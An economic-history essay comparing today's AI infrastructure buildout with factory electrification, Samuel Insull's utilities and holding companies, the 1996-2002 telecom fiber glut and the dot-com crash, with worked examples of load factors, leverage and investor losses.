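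At first, manufacturers put a large motor where the steam engine had been and left everything else unchanged. In 1895 one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. During the 1890s some factories began to arrange machines in groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor, so that workers could shut down one group while the others ran. This arrangement, called group drive, typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even the largest saving was about 0.75% of total cost.

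The third stage, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. This cost more upfront because each motor had to cover its machine's peak load. A motor that served a group could be sized for the group's average load plus a margin, because the machines rarely all worked hard at once. Factories with unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

The benefits came mainly from changes in how factories worked rather than from energy savings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft. With the ceiling clear, overhead cranes could carry material anywhere in the building. Workers had better light and cleaner air, and could control the speed of each machine more precisely. The engineer F. B. Crocker, summarizing manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that electric driving often raised output by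 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

The table uses Devine's figures. Productivity is indexed to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.6% a year from 1879 to 1919, and by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Manufacturers had needed increasing amounts of capital per unit of output for forty years, but between 1919 and 1929 they raised output by 64% with only 8% more capital and slightly fewer hours of work.

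According to David, the delay happened mainly because manufacturers would have lost money by replacing old plants that still worked. Devine adds that toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors, and that many small firms could not get electricity until utilities reached them. New factories changed first, and some old ones never did. A shoe factory in Maine still used a motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

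The link between unit drive and the productivity surge is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody collected figures on how factories distributed their power. Devine dates the spread of unit drive to the 1920s from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities. Motor capacity per unit of capital also rose by more than a third in that decade, which is consistent with factories installing many small motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, agree that the electric factory was central but do not think the technology alone explains the timing. They also point to the labor market after the First World War, when immigration fell and wages rose, giving manufacturers a stronger reason to save labor.

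### Why the power stations did not have to wait

Electric light was useful to a shopkeeper the evening he installed it, without any rebuilding, and customers could see it from the street. *The Electric City* (Platt, 1991), a history of electricity in Chicago, reports that the Chicago Edison Company sold 6.6 million kilowatt-hours in 1893 and 14.3 million in 1898, despite a depression during most of those years. Nearly three-quarters of the 1898 sales were for lighting. Nationally, electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

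Samuel Insull, once Edison's secretary, took over Chicago Edison in 1892. It was one of about 20 electric companies that together served 5,000 customers in a city of a million people, according to PBS. Electricity was a luxury at about 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even well-off families often used electric light only in the parlor when they had guests, and lit the other rooms with gas.

Insull's main problem was that a station had to generate electricity at the moment customers used it. His company needed enough equipment for the darkest evenings in December, and most of it stood idle for the rest of the year. Load factor measures this as average use divided by peak use over a period, usually a year.

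Suppose a station has a peak load of 1,000 kilowatts and an average load of 300. Its load factor is 30%, and it sells about 2.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. If interest and other fixed costs are $100,000 a year, they come to 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose the station then finds daytime customers who raise the average load to 400 kilowatts without raising the peak. It sells 3.5 million kilowatt-hours, and the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 2.9 cents. The station needs more coal but no new equipment. If the coal for each extra kilowatt-hour costs half a cent, the station can sell the extra units for one cent each and still increase its profit.

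Insull explained the idea to engineering students in an 1898 lecture, printed in Scientific American Supplement's *The Development Of The Central Station Part 2*. The previous winter, the company's load had peaked at about 4:30 p.m. on December 20, for less than half an hour. An office building had a load factor of about 3.7%, equivalent to 323 hours a year of full use of the equipment reserved for it. Scientific American Supplement's *The Development Of The Central Station Part 3*, the next part of the lecture, gives load factors of 7% for a small fancy-goods shop, 35% for customers who bought power for machinery, and 48% for an all-night restaurant. To sell at cost, the company would have to charge its worst customers more than four times as much per unit as its best.

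Insull therefore charged for the two costs separately. From 1897 he installed a new British meter that recorded each customer's peak as well as total use. Customers paid a high rate on an initial amount of electricity, set by their peak, to cover the equipment kept ready for them, and a much lower rate on the rest. The average household's price fell by 32% in 1898. His salesmen then looked for people who used electricity at off-peak hours. They offered landlords discounts on lighting apartment hallways, where lamps burned late into the night, and courted owners of office elevators, which ran mostly by day.

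Streetcars and elevated trains were much larger customers. In 1902 Insull agreed to supply the Lake Street Elevated for a fixed annual charge on its peak demand plus less than a cent per kilowatt-hour, about a third of what other large power users paid. In return the railway guaranteed a load factor of at least 35% and had to pay for that much electricity even if it used less. By 1907 Insull supplied almost 30% of the power used by Chicago's transit companies, up from 1.6% in 1902, and they bought more than half of his output. Their evening rush overlapped with the lighting peak, but Platt reports that the whole system's load factor still rose from 30% to 40% between 1898 and 1908.

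Low utilization therefore mostly reflected uneven demand rather than overbuilding. A station that averaged 30% of capacity could be fully used on the evening of peak demand that determined its size, and its owner could earn a good profit if prices covered the cost of idle capacity.

### Monopoly and the recovery of capital

Insull also made sure nobody else built a second system beside his. He persuaded General Electric, which controlled most of the important patents, to give him exclusive rights to its equipment in the Chicago area. He then bought his rivals, usually scrapped their machinery, and connected their customers to his lines. Between 1892 and 1898 Chicago Edison paid $2.7 million for 15 companies and plants. Their physical property was worth about half that, and the rest of the price was for their customers and the end of their competition.

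In 1898 Samuel Insull asked his fellow utility managers to accept public regulation. He proposed that cities grant exclusive franchises and that public bodies set prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. Wisconsin and New York created state utility commissions in 1907, and most other states soon had one.

Regulated monopoly suited an industry with expensive equipment. For example, a utility might spend $10 million on a power station and the mains to its customers. Its running costs are $1.5 million a year, and the commission lets it collect another $1 million for depreciation and a return on the investment. If it sells 50 million kilowatt-hours a year, it charges 5 cents each, including 2 cents for capital, and recovers the original $10 million in about ten years. If a rival lays its own $10 million of mains and takes half of the customers, each company needs 4 cents a kilowatt-hour for capital.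 They may well cut prices instead, as parallel railroads did, and then neither recovers its money.

The commission can also protect the utility from a forecast that turns out too high. If sales are only 40 million kilowatt-hours and running costs don't change, it can raise the price to 6.25 cents. Customers then pay for the mistake, which is also a risk today when utilities build for data centers. This protection is limited because a utility cannot force anyone to buy. A factory or hotel could install its own generator, and in Chicago 121 new private plants opened in 1900 alone. By 1910, after years of falling prices, the number of new plants had dropped to 17. Across the country, utilities supplied 36% of the power used by factory motors in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

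Insull also built cautiously where he could. According to his 1898 lecture, companies usually bought enough land and laid enough cable for many years of growth, but sensibly kept only a year or so of surplus generating equipment, because generators could go out of date quickly. The first large steam turbine at his Fisk Street station started in October 1903, and within four years the company was replacing the station's turbines with machines of the same size and cost that produced 140% more power. The cables and buildings stayed in use, and sales were growing so fast that the replacements did not sit idle.

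### Pyramids of holding companies

Local utilities were often too small to raise money cheaply or employ their own specialists. A holding company, which exists mainly to own controlling shares in other companies, could do both for dozens of them. *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (Kent, 1993) lists other benefits claimed by defenders of holding companies, such as bulk buying and service to small towns. By 1930, 19 holding companies controlled 90% of American operating companies, which generated and delivered the power.

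Holding companies also let their owners control large companies with very little of their own money. An operating company with $100 million of assets might be financed by $50 million of bonds, $30 million of nonvoting preferred stock, and $20 million of common stock. Whoever buys half of the common stock, for $10 million, effectively controls the company. If the buyer is a holding company that raises its $10 million in the same proportions, it has only $2 million of common stock, and a second holding company can control it for $1 million. If the second company also raises its money this way, it has $200,000 of common stock, so a promoter with $100,000 can control the original $100 million company. Some real pyramids had as many as ten layers, according to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*.

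The same structure magnifies losses. Suppose the operating company earns $8 million a year before interest, all the bonds pay 5%, and all the preferred stock pays 6%. The operating company pays $4.3 million to its bondholders and preferred shareholders. The first holding company receives half of the remaining $3.7 million, or $1.85 million, which is several times what it owes its own investors. But if earnings fall by 40%, to $4.8 million, only $0.5 million remains for the operating company's common shareholders. The first holding company gets $250,000, exactly enough for the interest on its bonds. The second gets nothing and defaults, even though the operating company has missed no payments.

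State commissions could supervise an operating company but had little power over a parent company in another state. The SEC staff report *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) says that heavy debt and abusive dealings between related companies tended to prevent cuts in electricity prices. Investors had trouble working out the companies' earnings because the companies disclosed so little.

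### The collapse of 1932

By the late 1920s Insull chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*. To keep outsiders from buying control, he set up two investment companies, Insull Utility Investments and Corporation Securities, to hold shares in his group. In 1930 they bought out a rival investor, Cyrus Eaton, for about $56 million, most of it borrowed from banks against shares in the group.

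This made the group's survival depend on its share prices as well as its earnings. When prices fell in 1931, the banks demanded more shares as security, until the two investment companies had none left to pledge. In April 1932 both went into receivership, along with Middle West Utilities, Insull's main holding company. Insull resigned in June and left for Europe. The authorities brought him back in 1934 to stand trial for fraud, and a jury acquitted him.

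Demand for electricity fell much less than utility share prices. American utilities generated about 14% less power in 1932 than in 1929, and they passed the 1929 level by 1935. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago operating company, and Insull's utility in northern Illinois both stayed solvent, kept supplying their customers and kept paying their bondholders.

The losses fell mainly on people who owned shares or unsecured debt in the holding and investment companies. Many were customers and employees whom the companies had encouraged to buy stock. Shares in operating companies also fell steeply, but their owners still held part of a working business. Estimates of the total loss vary widely, partly because some measure from the inflated prices of 1929 and others from what investors had paid.

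In 1928, before the crash, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to investigate utilities, and the commission finished its report in 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act that August. The act generally limited each large interstate group to a single connected system and closely related businesses. It also required these groups to get federal approval to issue securities or buy utilities, and it restricted loans between their companies. Federal regulators had largely finished simplifying the groups by 1952. The act left local monopolies in place, and state commissions continued to set prices. Congress repealed it in 2005.

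### Two kinds of patience

The factory evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that firms may need many years to reorganize their work around AI, and that national productivity may barely move in the meantime. Small gains in 2026 would therefore not mean that the eventual gains will be small.

Factories took decades to work out how to use electric motors, but that does not mean owners of AI infrastructure can wait equally long for revenue. Insull's company could not have survived 30 years of idle power stations. It grew because lighting, elevators and streetcars brought in revenue well before factories had learned to use the motors. Some AI uses are similar, since a programmer can use a coding assistant without anyone redesigning the office. Warren and Gildea's estimate of current AI revenue suggests that AI also has early customers of this kind, but that argument rests on present demand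 rather than on investors' patience.

The comparison is weaker on monopoly and on the life of the equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and their rivals are building for many of the same customers, and no commission will raise the price of computing if they build too much. A long contract with a minimum payment, like the Lake Street Elevated's, can replace some of that protection, but only while the customer can pay. Insull could afford to scrap a four-year-old turbine because the cables, land and buildings around it kept earning. Most of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, so replacing it early would be much more expensive relative to the whole project.

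Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that too much debt often ruins investors in large buildouts even when the investments are productive. Insull's group fits that description well. An analyst could reasonably use it as a precedent for data centers financed through several layers of debt and use the factories Devine described to forecast productivity, and the two forecasts need not agree.

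## The telecom fiber buildout of 1996 to 2002

Electric utilities mostly recovered their costs because each had a local monopoly. In the late 1990s, by contrast, a dozen or more telephone and data companies built networks between the same American cities. Their customers used more data every year during and after the boom, but many of the companies still went bankrupt.

Telecom companies laid optical fiber, hair-thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of laser light. A long-haul cable runs from city to city and holds dozens or hundreds of strands. Local networks connect it to individual buildings.

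### The hundred-day claim

The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 opened local telephone service to competition and required the old monopolies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Long-distance service was already open to competition, but investors also financed long-haul builders because they expected the new local carriers to need a lot of capacity between cities. Doms (2004), in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, reports that listed American carriers raised their capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. Long-haul companies had both the largest rise and the largest fall.

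Many of these companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), the equipment makers' trade association traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, a long-distance company that owned UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. The Commerce Department repeated it in April 1998, citing a white paper that relied partly on WorldCom's data. Galbi's *Growth in the "New Economy"* notes that a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission gave a faster rate for 1999, doubling every 90 days.

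Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, tested the claim that traffic was doubling every hundred days in *Internet growth*, years before he wrote about the Railway Mania. Traffic had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading, but since early 1997 it had roughly doubled each year. Over four years, doubling every year multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every hundred days multiplies it by about 25,000.

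He also used simple arithmetic to show that the claim could not be true. The American internet backbone, the network of main long-distance links, carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied that traffic almost 17 million times. Divided among 500 million users, a generous count, it would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second per person, day and night. Most people had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

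Carriers treated their traffic figures as trade secrets, so outsiders had little data to check the claim. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, put more weight on real uncertainty, since new technology and new rules had made the industry very hard to forecast. That is a fair defence of people who invested in 1997, just after traffic had grown a hundredfold in two years, but a weaker one of those who invested in 2000, because Odlyzko and a colleague had published evidence in October 1998 that traffic was doubling yearly. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the long-haul builder Level 3, was still telling financial analysts that the supply of fiber could not possibly keep up with demand.

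### Parallel cables and better lasers

One of the two causes of the surplus was that many companies built on the same routes. Doms counts four companies with nationwide fiber networks in 1990 and ten in 2000, while the country's fiber routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Twenty long-haul companies served Chicago and twenty served Minneapolis, up from about five each in 1990. A consultant in Washington told Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that companies were laying cable next to fiber a rival had buried the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

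Doms compares the buildout to a patent race, in which each company hopes to finish first and win the market. One network that reaches twenty cities is also worth more than two that reach ten each, so every entrant built a large one. Because digging a trench costs far more than the fiber that goes into it, carriers sensibly laid many more strands than they needed, up to 432 in a cable, to avoid digging again.

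The number of companies on a route overstates the number of trenches. If one carrier builds from New York to Chicago and another from Chicago to Denver, they can swap strands of fiber, and both will then advertise a network from New York to Denver. Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separated the miles that carriers owned from those they swapped or leased, and found excessive entry only when it included the swaps and leases. There was still a surplus of fiber, because a reasonable number of cables can contain far too many strands. Some carriers, including Global Crossing and Qwest, also reported capacity sold in swaps to investors as revenue, which made demand look stronger than it was.

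The other cause was wavelength multiplexing, which sends several colors of laser light down one strand at once, each carrying its own data. Before 1996 a strand carried a single color. The best equipment sent eight colors in 1996, for a total of 20 gigabits per second, and 160 in 2000, for a total of 400. The best equipment therefore raised the capacity of a strand twentyfold in four years, while internet traffic grew about sixteenfold. In principle, carriers could have handled all the traffic growth on the strands they were already using in 1996 by changing the equipment at the ends, and each improvement in the lasers also increased the capacity of their rivals' networks.

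### Falling prices with doubling demand

Suppose several carriers serve a route with 100 units of capacity. Customers use 50 units and pay $200 a year for each, so the carriers take in $10,000, which just covers their costs. Traffic then doubles every year.

Capacity grows by 165% a year, the rate that Odlyzko measured between 1996 and early 2001 on the link from the United States to the Swiss university network. Prices fall by 45% a year, equivalent to the 70% drop over two years that the research firm TeleGeography found in long-haul lease prices, according to Light Reading. Costs rise by 21% a year, about the pace at which American carriers' capital spending grew from 1995 to 2000.

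| Year | Traffic | Capacity | Utilization | Price per unit | Revenue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50% | $200.00 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 265 | 38% | $110.00 | $11,000 | $12,100 |
| 2 | 200 | 702 | 28% | $60.50 | $12,100 | $14,600 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,861 | 21% | $33.28 | $13,300 | $17,700 |
| 4 | 800 | 4,932 | 16% | $18.30 | $14,600 | $21,400 |

After four years the carriers have sixteen times as much traffic, but their revenue has grown by less than half and covers only about two-thirds of their costs. Carrying extra data costs almost nothing, so carriers with idle capacity undercut one another, as parallel railroads did, and prices fall.

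A builder who believed the hundred-day claim would have thought this expansion far too small, because traffic growing by a factor of 12.5 a year would have filled the route within six months.

### How much of the fiber was dark

Dark fiber is fiber in the ground that nobody has connected to lasers and receivers. A carrier lights a strand by installing that equipment, and can then add channels, each using a different color of light, as customers arrive.

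Estimates of how much fiber was lit vary widely, mostly because analysts measured different things. The figures below come from Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002), Channel Futures (2001) and Laser Focus World.

| What the analysts measured | Estimate | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Strands lit, 2001 | 35% | Merrill Lynch |
| Strands lit, 2001 | 20% | TeleChoice |
| Strands lit, early 2003 | 10% | TeleGeography |
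| Channels lit on those strands, early 2003 | 10% | TeleGeography |
| Potential capacity into Chicago that was lit, early 2003 | 1.3% | TeleGeography |
| Average use of working capacity, 2002 | 10.7% | Merrill Lynch |

TeleGeography's two 10% figures together imply that carriers had lit about 1% of the cables' potential capacity, close to its estimate for Chicago. But the unlit 99% did not represent 99% of the money. Qwest said in a filing that lighting fiber cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). By that estimate, a company with a dark cable had spent a third to a half of the cost of a working one.

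The surplus of working equipment was much smaller. Merrill Lynch estimated that networks had historically averaged about 15% use, because carriers build for peak traffic and keep spare capacity in case a line fails. Compared with that average, the 10.7% use in 2002 was low but not absurd.

Some people in the industry predicted a shortage. OFS Fitel, a fiber manufacturer, argued that peak data traffic was about ten times the average, so average use of 10.7% implied a peak of 107% of capacity. Merrill Lynch thought the peak was five or six times the average, or 54% to 64% of capacity. The president of the equipment makers' association warned that some people would pick up the phone and get no dial tone. TeleChoice thought the country could run out of dark fiber as early as 2004.

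The predicted shortage did not happen. Communications of the ACM reports that companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the decade, and that much of the old fiber was still dark when it ended. The warnings about peaks were technically sensible, but several came from companies that sold fiber or from the equipment makers' association.

### High-yield bonds and vendor loans

American telecom companies borrowed more than $320 billion between 1999 and 2001, according to Noam's *The Fundamental Volatility of the Digital Economy*. Many of the new carriers sold high-yield (junk) bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower fairly likely to default.

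Some of these bonds paid no interest at first. An investor might buy a $1,000 bond for $567, receive nothing for five years, and then collect 12% a year on the full $1,000. A carrier that raised $1 billion this way would owe $1.76 billion after five years, and $211 million a year in interest from then on. It would have five years to find customers, but to keep building in the meantime it would have to keep selling bonds.

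Noam describes how the stock market encouraged the borrowing. Analysts judged carriers by how much fiber they had, so those that built more had higher share prices and could borrow more easily to build again. Internet companies' share prices were also rising. When investors became wary in 2000 and 2001, carriers that depended on new funding ran out of cash. By early 2002 the default rate on telecom debt was far above the average for all industries.

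Equipment makers lent money too, through vendor financing, in which the seller lends the customer the money to buy its product. Suppose an equipment maker sells $100 million of switches to a new carrier and lends it the full price. The switches cost $60 million to make, so the maker reports $100 million of revenue and a $40 million profit before it receives any cash. If the carrier repays $10 million and then goes bankrupt, the maker has to write off the other $90 million. It spent $60 million on the switches and received $10 million, so it lost $50 million on the sale.

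Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which connected office buildings to its network by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and another telecom company bought most of its assets for about $42 million. Such vendor financing exposed suppliers to the failure of their weakest customers. It also distorted the evidence about demand, because the suppliers' own loans funded some of the equipment sales that investors took as a sign of healthy customers. Some AI companies now have similar arrangements with their chip suppliers.

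### Global Crossing and WorldCom

More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002. Capital spending by the new local carriers fell by almost 80% from 2000 to 2002, and Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the 2001 fall in American business spending on information technology. He found little sign of overinvestment outside telecom and the dot-com companies.

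Global Crossing, which had built cables under the oceans and across several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with reported assets of about $22 billion. Its banks had lent $2.26 billion. GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing Ticks Up With Plan Approval* reports that the reorganization plan offered them about $300 million in cash, $175 million in new notes and some shares, for an estimated recovery of 22.7%. The banks' claims later traded above that. The company's bonds traded at only around 9 cents on the dollar, according to GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing Bank Holders Find Equity Value*.

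ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized Global Crossing, and the creditors received the rest. At that price, the whole company's shares were worth about $407 million, less than 2% of the assets it had reported when it filed for bankruptcy.

WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time, at $104 billion. WorldCom leased a lot of capacity from other carriers, often on long contracts that it could not cut back when its sales fell short. It hid part of this expense by recording it as capital expenditure, which spread the cost over many years. *MCI emerges from Chapter 11* puts the total overstatement of earnings at $11 billion. Most bondholders received 35.7 cents on the dollar, in new bonds and shares of the reorganized company, renamed MCI. A separate penalty of $500 million in cash and 10 million MCI shares went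 to investors whom WorldCom had defrauded (SEC 2004).

Per dollar of face value, WorldCom's bondholders recovered about four times the market price of Global Crossing's bonds, despite the fraud at WorldCom. This was probably because WorldCom also owned MCI's old long-distance business, which had millions of paying customers. Lenders to a company with an established business could recover some of their money when its new network earned less than expected.

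Level 3 avoided bankruptcy. It had been spending about $110 million a week on its network, and its shares fell 95%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Much of the industry's fiber sat unused for more than a decade, until video streaming and other new uses absorbed a large part of the surplus in the early 2010s.

Estimates from the time implied roughly that delay. If carriers had lit 1% of potential capacity at the end of 2002, traffic would have had to grow a hundredfold to fill it. That would have taken seven and a half years at 85% a year, one analyst's growth rate for 2002, and more than eleven years at the 50% that Merrill Lynch expected. Multiplexing also continued to improve, so some strands were never needed.

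The main obstacle to faster growth was that most homes and businesses still had slow connections. Broadband rollout took longer than the industry had expected, and long-haul carriers could do little to speed it up. Demand for their fiber depended on other companies upgrading the last mile of wire to each customer.

### Is this the closest parallel to AI?

The case for comparing AI with fiber is strong. Rival firms are again building at the same time, often with borrowed money. Fiber's buyers and sellers relied on growth figures from interested parties, and forecasts of AI demand also come largely from companies that sell AI services or chips. Better chips and more efficient software increase the capacity each dollar of equipment provides, much as multiplexing did for fiber, so AI capacity could grow much faster than spending. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) thinks that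 a crash could resemble the fiber bust, with heavy losses for investors and cheap assets for utilities and infrastructure funds. During the telecom shakeout, a commentator in Knowledge at Wharton similarly predicted that buyers would get whole networks for pennies on the dollar.

One of the two main replies is that today's builders are richer. IEEE ComSoc points out that the largest AI spenders produce far more cash than the fiber companies did, and Global Crossing had nothing like Amazon's retail business or Google's advertising to pay its lenders. That wealth matters a lot for which companies fail, but it is weak evidence of whether the assets will earn back their cost. The reply has also weakened as the hyperscalers' free cash flow has fallen.

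The other reply, from Warren and Gildea, is that customers are already paying for AI capacity, whereas carriers in 2002 had lit only a small part of the fiber they had laid. Anyone with an internet connection can also use AI immediately, while use of the fiber had to wait for broadband. These differences are the best reason to expect a better outcome for AI.

But British railways also had plenty of customers in 1845, and a shortage of capacity can quickly become a surplus. Odlyzko describes the Swiss link as extremely congested at the end of 1998, when it could carry 8 megabits per second. The network tripled the link's capacity that December and had raised it to 310 megabits per second by the end of November 2000. Traffic grew about 88% a year throughout, apart from a brief spurt after the 1998 upgrade. If the link was full at 8 megabits per second, customers were using roughly 9% of its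 capacity two years later.

The assets also differ, to AI's disadvantage, because buried cable can sit unused far longer than chips and still be useful when demand arrives. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* therefore advises regulators to distinguish reusable infrastructure from assets whose value depends on a single developer or model design. Data-center buildings and grid connections resemble buried cable, and chips resemble the lasers at its ends.

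Telecom carriers could put off much of their spending on lasers until customers appeared, and AI companies can do the same with chips if they finish the building before ordering them. An owner who waits risks about a third of the cost of a campus, while one who fills the building with chips in advance risks all of it. But surplus chips go out of date, so a glut would probably hold down prices for a few years rather than a decade.

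### Payback, surplus and losses

Many of the original investors never got their money back. Global Crossing shows how much the return depends on the purchase price. Its cables were a terrible investment for those who paid to build them, but possibly a good one for ST Telemedia, which bought into the company out of bankruptcy in 2003. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt, several times the value implied by ST Telemedia's purchase, although ST Telemedia had put in more money by then.

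The surplus lasted longer for some assets than for others. In 2002 Merrill Lynch expected average use of working networks to return to its normal 15% by late 2003 or early 2004, but the surplus of unlit fiber lasted until the 2010s, and some strands probably never carried traffic. Lease prices fell by 70% in two years.

Shareholders, lenders and suppliers lost money, but taxpayers did not have to rescue the carriers. Noam (2006) estimates that telecom shares worldwide lost $4 trillion in value and that the industry accumulated more than $1 trillion in debt. Much of the lost share value was paper gains from the boom, so the $4 trillion overstates what investors had put in. Lenders' losses depended on the company's other business and the seniority of their claims, ranging from about 64% for most WorldCom bondholders to about 90% for Global Crossing bondholders, judging by the market price.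 Customers gained the most, because they paid far less for data than the networks had cost to build.

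## The dot-com boom

Dot-com companies were quite different businesses from the carriers that laid fiber during the same years, although people often treat the two booms as one. A dot-com company sold goods, advertising or services through a website. It used the network but owned little of it, and it spent most of its money on advertising, staff and discounts, which leave a creditor almost nothing to sell. Shareholders therefore supplied most of the money, first through venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, and then through the stock market. They also took most of the losses, which spread less through lenders than the telecom carriers' losses did.

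### The fall of the Nasdaq

Most technology companies listed their shares on the Nasdaq exchange, so its main index, the Nasdaq Composite, is the usual measure of the boom. The index stood at about 1,000 in August 1995, when the browser company Netscape went public, and closed at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000. By October 9, 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114.11. Over the same period, the Dow Jones index fell 27% and the broader S&P 500 fell 44%, according to AP's *Nasdaq reaches for dot com peak* (2013). Internet shares fell faster than the Nasdaq. An index of 400 dot-com stocks described in Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000, then lost 80% in the next nine months.

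Before adjusting for inflation, the Nasdaq took 15 years to set another record, closing at 5,056.06 on April 23, 2015, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015). The old peak was 6,908 in 2015 dollars, according to Fox Business' *By the numbers* (2015), and Goldfarb and Kirsch date the inflation-adjusted recovery to January 2018. Dividends would shorten the recovery time a little. The companies in the index had also changed. It held 1,207 technology stocks in 2000 and 443 in 2015, so an investor who bought a handful of internet shares could have done far better or far worse than the index.

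### eToys, Amazon and Cisco

| Shares | Peak | Fall from peak | Back above peak | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | March 2000 | 78% | April 2015 | 15 years |
| eToys | October 1999 | 99.9% | never | none |
| Amazon | December 1999 | 94% | October 2009 | 10 years |
| Cisco | March 2000 | nearly 90% | December 2025 | almost 26 years |

eToys opened an online toy store in 1997. It first sold shares to the public in May 1999, at $20 each, and raised $166 million. According to the company history *eToys Inc*, the stock market valued it at $7.8 billion by the end of the first day, against $5.6 billion for Toys "R" Us. eToys had sold $34 million of goods in its latest financial year, which Toys "R" Us could sell in about a day. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, followed a strategy that people called "get big fast". The company lost money on advertising and warehouses in order to become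 the largest seller before its rivals did, and expected profits to follow.

eToys shares reached $84.35 in October 1999. According to E-Commerce Times' *The Last Days of eToys*, they had already dropped to $13.06 by the day the Nasdaq peaked because investors had seen the company's losses. In the last quarter of 2000, eToys lost $74.5 million on sales of $131.2 million, or 57 cents for every dollar of sales. CNNfn's *EToys files for bankruptcy* (2001) reports that the company told investors in February 2001 that its shares, then trading at 9 cents, were worthless. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

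Measured from eToys' $7.8 billion valuation, nearly all of this loss fell on shareholders, but much of that value was never cash that anyone had invested. The company had raised $166 million from its public offering and $100 million from a sale of preferred stock in June 2000, on top of earlier venture capital. Its liabilities were about $274 million, more than its assets would fetch, according to Pinsent Masons' *eToys to file for bankruptcy*. Some of those liabilities were bonds paying 6.25%, according to eToys' *Prospectus Supplement No. 2*. In cash terms, lenders and suppliers had about as much at stake as the people who had bought new shares since May 1999. The dot-coms as a group can fairly be described as funded by shareholders, though to varying degrees.

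Amazon used much the same strategy. Its shares peaked on December 10, 1999 and had lost 94% by September 2001, though the business was improving for most of that time. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) reported that the shares had dropped more than 80% in a year in which sales rose from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion. By the company's own favorable definition, its operating loss shrank from 26% of sales in the last quarter of 1999 to 6% a year later. Amazon made its first annual profit in 2003, according to figures that the investor Tunguz collected. The shares passed their 1999 closing high on October 23, 2009 (Elfenbein, 2009, *Amazon Hits New High*).

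An investor who bought Amazon at its dot-com peak had about 45 times the original money by June 2026, a return of about 15% a year for 26 years. The split-adjusted share price went from $5.33 at the peak to $0.30 at the low and $238.55 in June 2026, according to TickerLeague's *Historical return extremes for Amazon (AMZN) from 1997 to 2026*. But few people in 1999 could have been sure of picking Amazon over eToys. If an investor had put equal sums into ten such companies at their peaks, and nine became worthless while the tenth was Amazon, the portfolio would have grown to about 4.5 times its original value, which is less than 6% a year. The investor would also have had to keep holding Amazon after it fell 94%.

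Cisco is the most troubling of the three for anyone who thinks profits protect investors. It made the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, and it was profitable. Its revenue grew by nearly 60% a year from 1995 to 2000, and in March 2000 it briefly became the world's most valuable company, at more than $550 billion. Analysts expected sales to grow by over 35% in each of the next two years, or more than 80% in total. Instead, customers cut their spending, and Cisco's sales fell in both fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2003, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*. By October 2002 the company was worth about $60 billion.

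Cisco's shares closed at $80.25 on December 10, 2025, just above the $80.06 of March 27, 2000. Demand for AI equipment drove much of the final rise (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025, *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*). In May 2026 the shares traded at $119.36, which valued the company at more than $450 billion (Estrada, 2026, *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*). That total was still below its 2000 peak because Cisco had bought back so many shares. Consumer prices had nearly doubled since 2000, so even $119 bought less than $80 had then, though the dividends Cisco began paying in 2011 made up some of the difference. The internet traffic that Cisco's equipment carried kept growing throughout, but investors in 2000 had paid for more growth than arrived.

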